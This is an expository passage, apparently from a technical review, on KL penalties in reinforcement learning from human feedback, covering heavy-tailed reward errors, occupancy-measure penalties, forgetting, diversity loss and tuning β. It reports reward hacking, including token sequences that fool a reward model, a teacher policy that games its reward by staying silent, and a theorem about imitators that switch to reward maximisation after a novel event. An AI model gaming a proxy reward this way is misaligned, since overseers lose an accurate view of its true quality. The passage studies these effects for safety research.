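| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed quantity can't gain much on average when KL is small. If the true value is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit as KL goes to zero, while the true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to the lack of improvement in true value, and the theorem doesn't imply that the resulting responses are harmful.

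The outlook is much better when V and X are independent and both light-tailed. If V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The tilt explains why. Since exp((V + X)/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), tilting towards high errors has no effect on V when the two are independent, and true value rises as if the reward model were perfect. (The proof printed in the paper assumes its conclusion in the last step. The argument here works for tails that fall faster than any exponential, such as normal ones.)

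Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model errs only on mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4, so they are light-tailed and don't favour any level of quality on average. But nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the selected scores rise, the average true value approaches 1. The paper gives 0, which seems to be a slip. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and value explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

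### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model, which gave the sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward, at a KL of

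0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

A policy with the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats could instead restrict itself to the best 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's own responses, so exploiting this sequence is a very poor use of a KL budget.

The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a worse one may exist. Even if the theorem's policies exist, training may not find them, because reinforcement learning has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training.

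This result cannot occur if the reward is bounded. If all scores lie within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality implies that K nats of divergence can raise the average score by at most R√(K/2). At 0.082 nats, that limit is about a fifth of the range. Clipping scores imposes such a bound, but it can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

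Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, leave the reward alone and replace KL with the Rényi divergence. For an order a above 1, this is

D_a(π ‖ π_ref) = log E_π[(π/π_ref)^(a−1)] / (a − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches KL as a approaches 1, and at a = 2 it equals the logarithm of the coverage coefficient from chi-squared preference optimisation. For the one-in-a-million output, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats, compared with a KL of 0.082. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws, that limiting this divergence on every prompt also limits the proxy reward.

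They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Since open reward models often look light-tailed, they made the tail heavy by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but levelled off after rising with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw a similar contrast when the policy itself found responses that a reward model scored far too highly. However, the penalty coefficient was 1 throughout and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL at these orders, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

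### Similar actions, different outcomes

When an agent acts many times in a row, small changes to each decision can add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose a reference policy raises or lowers a dose by one unit with equal probability, and a trained policy lowers it 55% of the time. The KL is only 0.005 nats per decision, or 5 nats over 1,000 decisions. After those 1,000 decisions, the trained policy's dose is 100 units lower on average, about three times the standard deviation under the reference.

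Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this kind of drift in a simulator of diabetes patients. The proxy reward counted the cost of insulin, and the trained policy tended to give slightly less of it than the reference policy did. The doses were similar, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

They therefore compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, which they call the occupancy measure. Suppose the proxy has correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference's own states and actions. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

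true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward also improves. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give such a guarantee in general.

They compared the penalties in four simulators and in a chat task, where a large reward model provided the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

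| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | n/a |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | n/a |
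| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

In the glucose simulator, nearly all the improvement came from penalising changes in states as well as actions. In the gridworld, a small artificial task about watering tomatoes, neither penalising states nor replacing KL with chi-squared helped much by itself, but together they raised the reward from 6.33 to 9.17. The chat results provide little evidence about either change. A single-turn response counts as one action, so the state and action penalties coincide, and the difference of 0.13 between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between state and action penalties to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because what happens next depends on more than the model's own text.

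State frequencies are also harder to measure. A language model outputs the probability of its own text, but nobody has a formula for how often a policy leads to a given glucose level. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two policies' state frequencies with a second network trained to tell their states apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited states that the reference never reached. More training reduced these visits. They got better worst-case results by optimising for the least favourable true reward consistent with the assumed correlation between proxy and true reward. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, their network detected no states outside the reference's reach for any policy, but they acknowledge that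 it may have missed rare ones.

### A reference that only imitates people

Staying near the reference is reassuring only if the reference behaves well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a pretrained model imitates people, and that a policy close to the imitation isn't necessarily close to the people. Suppose people never take some action and the reference takes it 1% of the time. The KL of people from the reference is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference has zero KL from the reference but infinite KL from people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

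Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that combines every computable explanation of human behaviour, giving shorter programs more prior weight. Adding the clause "after event E, maximise reward instead" to any such explanation does not change how well it fits the data if E has never happened. If the clause takes Δ bits, the amended explanations keep at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL of at most about 0.69Δ nats from the imitator. For a 1,000-bit clause, the limit is about 690 nats. That is a lot for one response, but it is the total for everything the agent does afterwards. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

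This matters in practice only if four things are true. Imitators must leave some probability on actions that people would never take. Reinforcement learning must be able to increase that probability. Policies with near-maximal reward must be simple to describe. And imitators must be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student and served as the reference. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An ordinary KL penalty was difficult to tune, so they built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation into the policy.

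With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the reference also assigned high probability to silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the policy stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the reference's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

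The experiment clearly supports the premise about amplification. The evidence for leftover probability is less direct. If a policy is within 10 nats of the reference, its responses are typically at most about 22,000 times as likely as they were under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains such a silent teacher, but they didn't check the training data. Silence is simple, as the last premise requires. But language models readily continue any repeated pattern, so the result may reflect that tendency more than caution about unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence was probably close to optimal here, but that isn't why it was simple.

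In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token. They propose using a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people would give it, and that asks for help when the models disagree, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

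### Where the divergence lies in a response

Most of the KL in a single response can also come from near the start. Suppose that, on some prompt, the reference opens with a refusal 1% of the time and the policy 99% of the time, and that the two models continue identically when given the same opening. The behaviour has almost completely reversed, with a KL of 4.5 nats. All of it comes from the opening, and over a 300-token response it averages 0.015 nats per token.

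Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar pattern in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On stored answers to harmful requests, each model's divergence from its pretrained version was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Another model wrote the answers, so these figures aren't the KL that a penalty would measure on the policy's own responses.

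Qi and colleagues suggest that training puts little pressure on the policy to change the later tokens. Once a policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a response with a different opening, so reinforcement learning can't correct what would come after such an opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that later tokens follow so predictably from the opening that their probabilities have small gradients, which concentrates the training signal on the early tokens.

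The pattern doesn't always hold. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that divergence stays high throughout the response on safety prompts but is low on general prompts.

In verifiable-reward training, the changes are sparse but more spread out. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after two versions of such training, using a symmetric divergence related to KL. On competition mathematics, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for one version, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the other. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, but individual responses varied widely.

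When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's responses, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small number of tokens in the trained model's responses with the original model's choices removed the improvement. A model's abilities can therefore change greatly even when the average divergence per token is low.

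### What to monitor besides the average

Training code already computes the log-ratios needed to see many of these changes. In the first example, an ordinary response has a log-ratio of −0.01 and the newly common output has one of 9.2. That output stands out in a list of the largest log-ratios but barely affects the mean. A sample of 300 responses has a 95% chance of including it. If the policy gave it only once in 10,000 responses, the same chance would require about 30,000 responses.

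Developers can also report KL for each prompt or type of prompt, so that the average doesn't hide a large change on a few of them. Within responses, they can plot divergence by position and show its percentiles, as *Sparse but Critical* does, alongside the total for the whole response. For agents, they also need to track the states the policy reaches.

Good new behaviour also produces high log-ratios, so a high log-ratio is only a reason to read the response. None of these measurements will detect a harmful behaviour that appears only on prompts outside the sample.

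## Does staying close preserve old abilities and varied answers?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its reference, which still has those abilities, but training computes the penalty only on its own prompts. If those prompts all ask for advice, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in how the model translates French.

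InstructGPT's scores on public language benchmarks fell despite its KL penalty, a loss known as the "alignment tax", so its developers added a term for predicting pretraining text. The term is γ × E[log π(z)], where z is a passage of that text and γ is a weight. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that this term reduced the tax substantially. The developers also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests.

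### Forgetting and KL on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that distance on the new task can nevertheless predict forgetting elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under many settings. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it was verifiable-reward training, not preference training.

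At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on the old benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new skill, most steeply in mathematics.

Looking for a cause took hundreds of runs, so the researchers built a small task. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve explained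 less of the variation, 71%.

This is the forward KL, while the usual penalty uses the reverse KL. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well on the digits, with an R² of 0.93, so the direction may matter little for prediction. The correlation doesn't show that training needs an explicit penalty, because the language models that forgot least were trained without one.

Two further experiments on the digits are stronger evidence that the final distribution matters. In the first, the researchers worked out which correct labels stayed closest to the original network's answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

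In the running example, equally accurate policies can be at very different distances from the reference. Suppose B and C are both correct and A is wrong. The closest policy by reverse KL that is always correct keeps the reference's proportions of five Bs to one C, and is ln(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20 nats away. If the training examples all happen to be C, supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward a policy that always answers C, which is 3.00 nats away.

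### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find which feature of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. GRPO learned from the current policy's right and wrong answers. A simpler on-policy method that learned only from right answers gave similar results. SimPO, which learned from right and wrong answers in a fixed dataset, behaved like supervised fine-tuning, the fourth method. The benefit therefore came from on-policy samples. The researchers also prove that, with a yes-or-no reward, an idealised form of policy-gradient training converges to the closest always-correct policy. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form.

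In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, again with checkable answers. GRPO had a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The table gives results in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where GRPO used the penalty. A negative loss is an improvement.

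| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles also damaged this model's ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% before training to zero, whereas with GRPO it was 42.0%.

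These results seem to contradict the usual account of the two KL directions. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from its target to the policy, which should make the policy cover the whole target. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL to the tilted policy, which should make the policy favour a single peak. Chen and colleagues explain this with bell curves. Their target has a large peak for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. A policy with only one peak has to move away from the old-knowledge peak to reach the new task, and minimising reverse KL then causes slightly more forgetting than minimising forward KL.

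The result changes if the policy starts with two peaks, which better represents a language model with many kinds of behaviour. Training with reverse KL uses the policy's own samples. Those from the old peak already fit the target, so that peak stays almost unchanged while the other moves towards the new task. Training with forward KL uses samples from the new task, to which the policy assigns little probability. This stretches the second peak to cover them and then takes probability from the old one. Reverse KL also starts to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the policy already does.

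This argument concerns divergence from the tilted policy, while the penalty measures divergence from the reference. *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book also distinguishes the penalty from the reverse-KL form of the optimisation. The argument can't fully explain the runs at β = 0, because the formula for the tilted policy requires a positive β. Runs with and without the penalty both use on-policy sampling.

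Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forward KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, or a linear R² of only 0.27. On the puzzles, GRPO moved the smallest Llama by a KL of 71 without harming its other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning on the smallest Qwen's own correct general-knowledge answers moved it by only 3, yet it lost 14 points on other tasks. Some of the mismatch may come from pooling tasks, since KL per response depends on the response's length.

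The Qwen result is also evidence against the idea that a nearby target is enough to prevent forgetting. Correct answers sampled from the initial model are samples from the closest policy that is always correct, yet two passes over a fixed set of these answers caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass largely prevented it. Repeated updates on old samples probably pushed the model well past its target.

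### Equally good answers keep their old odds

The always-correct policy closest to the reference also keeps the reference's relative odds among correct responses, because the tilted policy doesn't change the odds between responses with equal reward. If A and C receive the same reward, A stays fourteen times as likely as C, however weak the penalty is.

When two responses have different rewards, the odds between them change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the same gap gives about 10⁴³. With β this small, a reward difference too small for people to notice can determine almost every response.

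Suppose A and C are the only two responses, with the same 14-to-1 odds under the reference. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives C.

| β | Equal rewards | C scores 0.1 more, reverse KL | C scores 0.1 more, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 16% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 99.94% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 6.7% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Under reverse KL, each response has at least a 10% share only when β is between about 0.021 and 0.23. If the reference favoured A by 20 nats, which is plausible for two long responses, the range would shrink to 0.0045–0.0056. A developer would be unlikely to hit that range by chance, and a different pair of responses would need a different β.

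### Is reverse KL to blame?

Many researchers attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to β and the rewards. They point out that when two answers earn equal rewards, a forward-KL penalty keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, just as a reverse-KL penalty does. In a simulation with two good regions, a model trained with either penalty could favour one region or cover both, depending on β.

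The table mostly supports them but also shows that the direction of the KL has some effect. As β falls, the share of the slightly worse answer shrinks exponentially under reverse KL and roughly in proportion to β under forward KL. At β = 0.01, A's share is 9% under forward KL and only 0.06% under reverse KL. The revised abstract by GX-Chen and colleagues lists the type of penalty, β, the reward and the reference among the factors that determine the optimal policy.

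Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. From each batch it takes the responses that score above a threshold, and picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference finds most likely. Each good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

In the tilted-policy formula, the bonus offsets differences in the reference model's probabilities for good responses, so they all become equally likely. If A and C are both good, a bonus of only 2.64β makes C as likely as A, which is 0.026 points at β = 0.01.

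The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model preferred. Many MARA runs gave both answers almost equally often. With equal rewards, the optimal policy still prefers 1, so the optimum alone can't explain the ordinary runs that ended with 2. Chance probably contributed, since an answer the policy happens to sample more often also gets more reinforcement.

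A second experiment used a learned reward model, so it is more relevant to preference training. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO.

| Method | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
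| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard error for distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a noticeable lead. A measure based on meaning showed no improvement over GRPO or RLOO. In a third experiment, on drug discovery, MARA found roughly 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

MARA is risky when the reward model is unreliable. Above the threshold, it stops favoring text that is more likely under the reference model, so nonsense that scores high enough becomes as desirable as a good answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different target distribution, in which outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards.

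### Matching the spread of human preferences

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) want a model to give competing answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. The tilted policy doesn't do this, because it also depends on the reference's odds. In the running example, 88% of people prefer C to A, but at β = 1 C makes up only 35% of the tilted policy's A and C answers.

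If the reference almost never gives a particular answer, the tilted policy may almost never give it either, even when the reward model represents preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse". They show that the reference also biases the result under other f-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL.

In pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward models were much less one-sided. The suspected cause is differences in length. This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear, because a model can express the same opinion in many ways, and each comparison covers only two responses.

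Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the reference from the formula. At β = 1, the optimum is proportional to exp(r), so C gets its 88% share against A. But with the entropy bonus, OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural text. The text's perplexity, which is higher when a model finds text less predictable, was about 2,300, compared with 7 under the KL penalty. The proposed method therefore applies the entropy bonus only where the reference's probability exceeds a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere.

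They trained both models with PPO on a reward model learned from human preferences. Their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT at β = 0.1. Although Llama matched preferences between pairs of responses more closely, its output became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79. Its responses also more than doubled in length. The thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.5, far above the probability of any long response, so the code presumably applied them to individual tokens. If so, the theorem about whole responses doesn't directly cover the experiment.

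Whether a model should give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them depends on the question. This makes sense for recommending a drink, but if 10% of people prefer a false answer, the model would give that answer 10% of the time.

### Where models lose variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The change at each stage is given as a percentage of the base model's variety.

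| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from the worked answers of only two other models, and their answers lost most of their variety before preference training began. Keeping a model close to such a reference can't restore that variety. The Instruct models started from Think's supervised model and recovered some variety by training on answers from more sources, but DPO then removed much of it.

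The reinforcement-learning stages used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so a policy can keep most of its variety without one. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty may help, but they didn't compare the same training with and without it. RL-Zero was also much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the decline remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. Lower variety also makes repeated sampling less useful. On the school problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. In creative writing, judges preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the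 effective number of different stories among the 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

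## How are the strength and the reference chosen, and when is the penalty dropped?

Before training with a KL penalty, developers choose the penalty's strength, β, and the reference model from which divergence is measured. The best β depends on how inaccurate the reward model is, which nobody knows in advance, so developers mostly try several values and compare the resulting models.

### A target distance or a fixed coefficient

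In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a distance instead of a coefficient and let a controller adjust β during training. After each batch, the controller calculates how far the measured KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

Here "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. The controller then changes β in proportion to the error:

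β_new = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, β is 0.1 and the latest batch has a KL of 15 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises to 0.102. If the KL were 9 nats, β would fall to 0.099. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so one noisy estimate can't disrupt the run, but doubling β takes about 35 updates.

A KL target doesn't depend on the reward scale. If every score were ten times larger, β would settle ten times higher. But β keeps falling while the KL is below the target, so the policy moves out to the target even if the extra distance doesn't improve its responses.

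Later projects often set β once and kept it. InstructGPT used 0.02, and Bai and colleagues used 0.001. With a fixed β, the policy's final distance from the reference depends on how much reward it can gain by moving away, and developers learn that distance only by running the training.

### Why a published β is a poor guide

The coefficients in the literature differ by a factor of hundreds. Among the table's sources, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value when a program checks the answers, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) list the values they tried with learned rewards in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

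| Source | Training | β |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | PPO, learned reward | 0.001 |
| InstructGPT | PPO, learned reward | 0.02 |
| *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* | Checked answers, typical value | 0.04 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | GRPO variant, learned reward, fixed reference | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | The same, with a reference that changes | 0.2 to 0.5 |
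| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries |

These values of β aren't directly comparable, because only the ratio of β to the reward scale matters and reward models have no common scale. Ordinary GRPO also divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, so the effective β varies between prompts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 if the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 if it succeeds once in a hundred tries. A β of 0.04 then has the same effect as 0.02 on the original rewards for the easier prompt and 0.004 for the harder one, so the penalty is weaker on the prompt the policy rarely solves.

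*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* counted how many successful groups of samples a small model needed to learn. The number was about the same with both a KL penalty (β = 1) and division by the standard deviation as with neither.

The effect of a given β also depends on response length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 48-token summary has a KL of about 0.5 nats and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning has a KL of 200 nats. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, β = 0.04 lowers the reward by about 0.02 points for the summary and 8 points for the reasoning.

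In DPO, β multiplies the log-ratios inside the loss, since there is no separate penalty term. Some versions of the loss also divide each log-ratio by the response's length, so for 50-token responses, a β of 5 in those versions is equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the ordinary loss.

### Resetting the reference

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, but developers can reset it during training. To do this, they copy the current policy and measure KL from that copy in the next stage.

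If every stage reaches its optimum, k stages at β end at the same policy as a single run at β/k, because each stage multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β):

π_k ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β) × … × exp(r/β) = π_ref × exp(r / (β/k))

Ideal resets can therefore reach only policies that a weaker penalty could also reach. With enough resets, the total distance is limited only by the best response's probability.

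*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that resets make the high-reward policy easier to reach. It shows that after k ideal stages on a single prompt, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most (β/k) × log(1/p), where p is the starting model's probability of giving a best response. In the running example at β = 1, p is 0.05, so the shortfall is at most 3.0 points after one stage and 1.5 after two. The actual shortfalls are 1.19 and 0.62.

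One argument against a fixed reference is that a policy can lose its best response while its average reward rises. Suppose the best response scores 1 and has a probability of 10%, a runner-up scores 0.9 and has 70%, and a bad response scores 0 and has 20%. The average reward is 0.73. Basic policy-gradient training changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.027 for the best response and 0.119 for the runner-up. The runner-up's logit rises so much more that the best response becomes slightly less likely. A KL penalty doesn't help at the first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference.

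Huang and colleagues construct a case where training with a fixed reference takes a number of steps that grows exponentially as the required accuracy tightens, even though the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. A penalty strong enough to protect the best response would also keep the policy from getting close to the maximum reward. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty, and the number of steps grows only polynomially. The guarantee covers policies that adjust weights on fixed features, which is much simpler than training a whole language model. It also assumes the reward is correct, so it doesn't show whether reaching the maximum is a good idea when the reward model has errors.

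### Do resets help with a learned reward?

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, using a large reward model's preferences in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on these preferences and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the large model preferred to the reference summaries.

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
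|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets brought large gains in three of the four GRPO comparisons and made little difference to DPO.

To test whether a weaker penalty would work as well as resetting the reference, the researchers compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. If each stage reaches its optimum, five stages at 0.3 produce the same policy as one fully optimized run at 0.06. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets. None of the other fixed values of β they tried matched resets either. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive stages beat a constant β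 but still did worse than resets.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs didn't have quite the same target. At 200 steps per stage, 1,200 steps make six stages, which correspond to β = 0.05. The code also used the standard KL loss from the TRL library. Tang and Munos traced the forward-KL gradient to that library, whereas the β/k rule holds for reverse KL. Neither detail seems likely to explain such a large gap.

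Since the proxy rewards were about equal, easier optimisation can't be the whole explanation. Ackermann and colleagues also point to changes within each stage. Just after a reset, the gradient becomes large and the reward rises quickly. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next stage starts from a region where the reward is more reliable. Longer stages generally worked better but required more compute.

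### Penalising the gradient instead

This led the researchers to penalise the size of the gradient directly and drop the KL penalty. Gradient regularisation maximises

average proxy reward − γ × ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength. The idea is to avoid narrow peaks, where a tiny change in the policy loses a lot of reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses and the proxy score changes abruptly, the proxy must be wrong about some of them.

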